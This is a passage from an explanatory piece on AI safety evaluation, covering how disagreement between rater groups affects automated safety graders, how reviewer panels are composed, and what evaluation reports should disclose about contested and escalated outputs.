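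Lail tested the idea on 3,113 pairs of sentences, each with labels from 100 people who judged how the sentences were related. When the budget allowed more labels for a tenth of the pairs, choosing those with the most uncertainty from the grader's lack of knowledge removed 83% more error than choosing those with the most total uncertainty. However, the much simpler rule of choosing the pairs with the fewest existing labels did about as well. The grader's stated confidence was unreliable, averaging above 90 out of 100 even though its predictions were often far from the human ratings. The distinction between lack of knowledge and total uncertainty is useful to developers, but the data were not about safety, so the study gives little evidence about how much the full method would help a safety grader.

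When the problem is ignorance, the developer should collect more ratings. When people disagree, another review will mostly reproduce the views of whoever is on the panel. If output 3 goes to five reviewers who vote independently, the chance of an "unsafe" majority depends heavily on their groups:

| Reviewers | Chance of an "unsafe" majority |
|---|---|
| Five from A | 16% |
| Three from A and two from B | 49% |
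| Five from B | 94% |

Escalating the output to five people from group A would therefore make the verdict look more carefully considered while still excluding group B. Escalation helps with a dispute between groups only if the reviewers include members of both. Even then, the mixed panel's verdict is close to random, so the developer still needs a rule for deciding.

Discussion could improve on a simple vote if one side knows something the other doesn't. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga review evidence that members of socially similar groups are less likely to voice dissent and examine information less critically. But they warn that adding a few people from marginalised groups to an unsupportive setting may achieve little. A sole reviewer from group B could easily defer to four from group A. Reviewers should therefore record their verdicts and reasons before and after the discussion, and be able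 to report that the dispute remains unresolved.

### What an evaluation report should publish

A safety score is hard to interpret if readers don't know how the developer resolved disagreements. The report should state the rule and the reason for choosing it. The developer should fix both before seeing the results, since otherwise it could pick the rule that gives the most favourable score. The report should also describe the groups and state how many raters each had, whose harm they were asked to consider, and who settled the cases that the policy left open.

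For each group, the report should give the grader's agreement with the group's ratings, the sampling error, and a typical member's agreement with the same ratings. It should list missed violations and false alarms separately, because the grader can have the same overall agreement with two groups while being too lenient for one and too strict for the other.

The report should also include the share of contested outputs, for example those on which the majorities of at least two groups differ. Suppose the majority of every group accepts 900 of 1,000 outputs and rejects 60, and the groups divide over the other 40. The share of "safe" outputs could range from 90% to 94%, depending on the rule. If a newer model scored one percentage point higher than an older one, which appeared safer could depend on the rule. With small groups, some majorities will differ by chance, so the report should include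 the minimum gap required to count an output as contested.

Developers should also report escalated outputs, because leaving them out would limit the results to the cases that were easiest for the grader, which are also likely to be those on which people agree most. Readers need to know how many outputs were escalated, which groups the reviewers came from, and how many disputes the reviewers failed to resolve.
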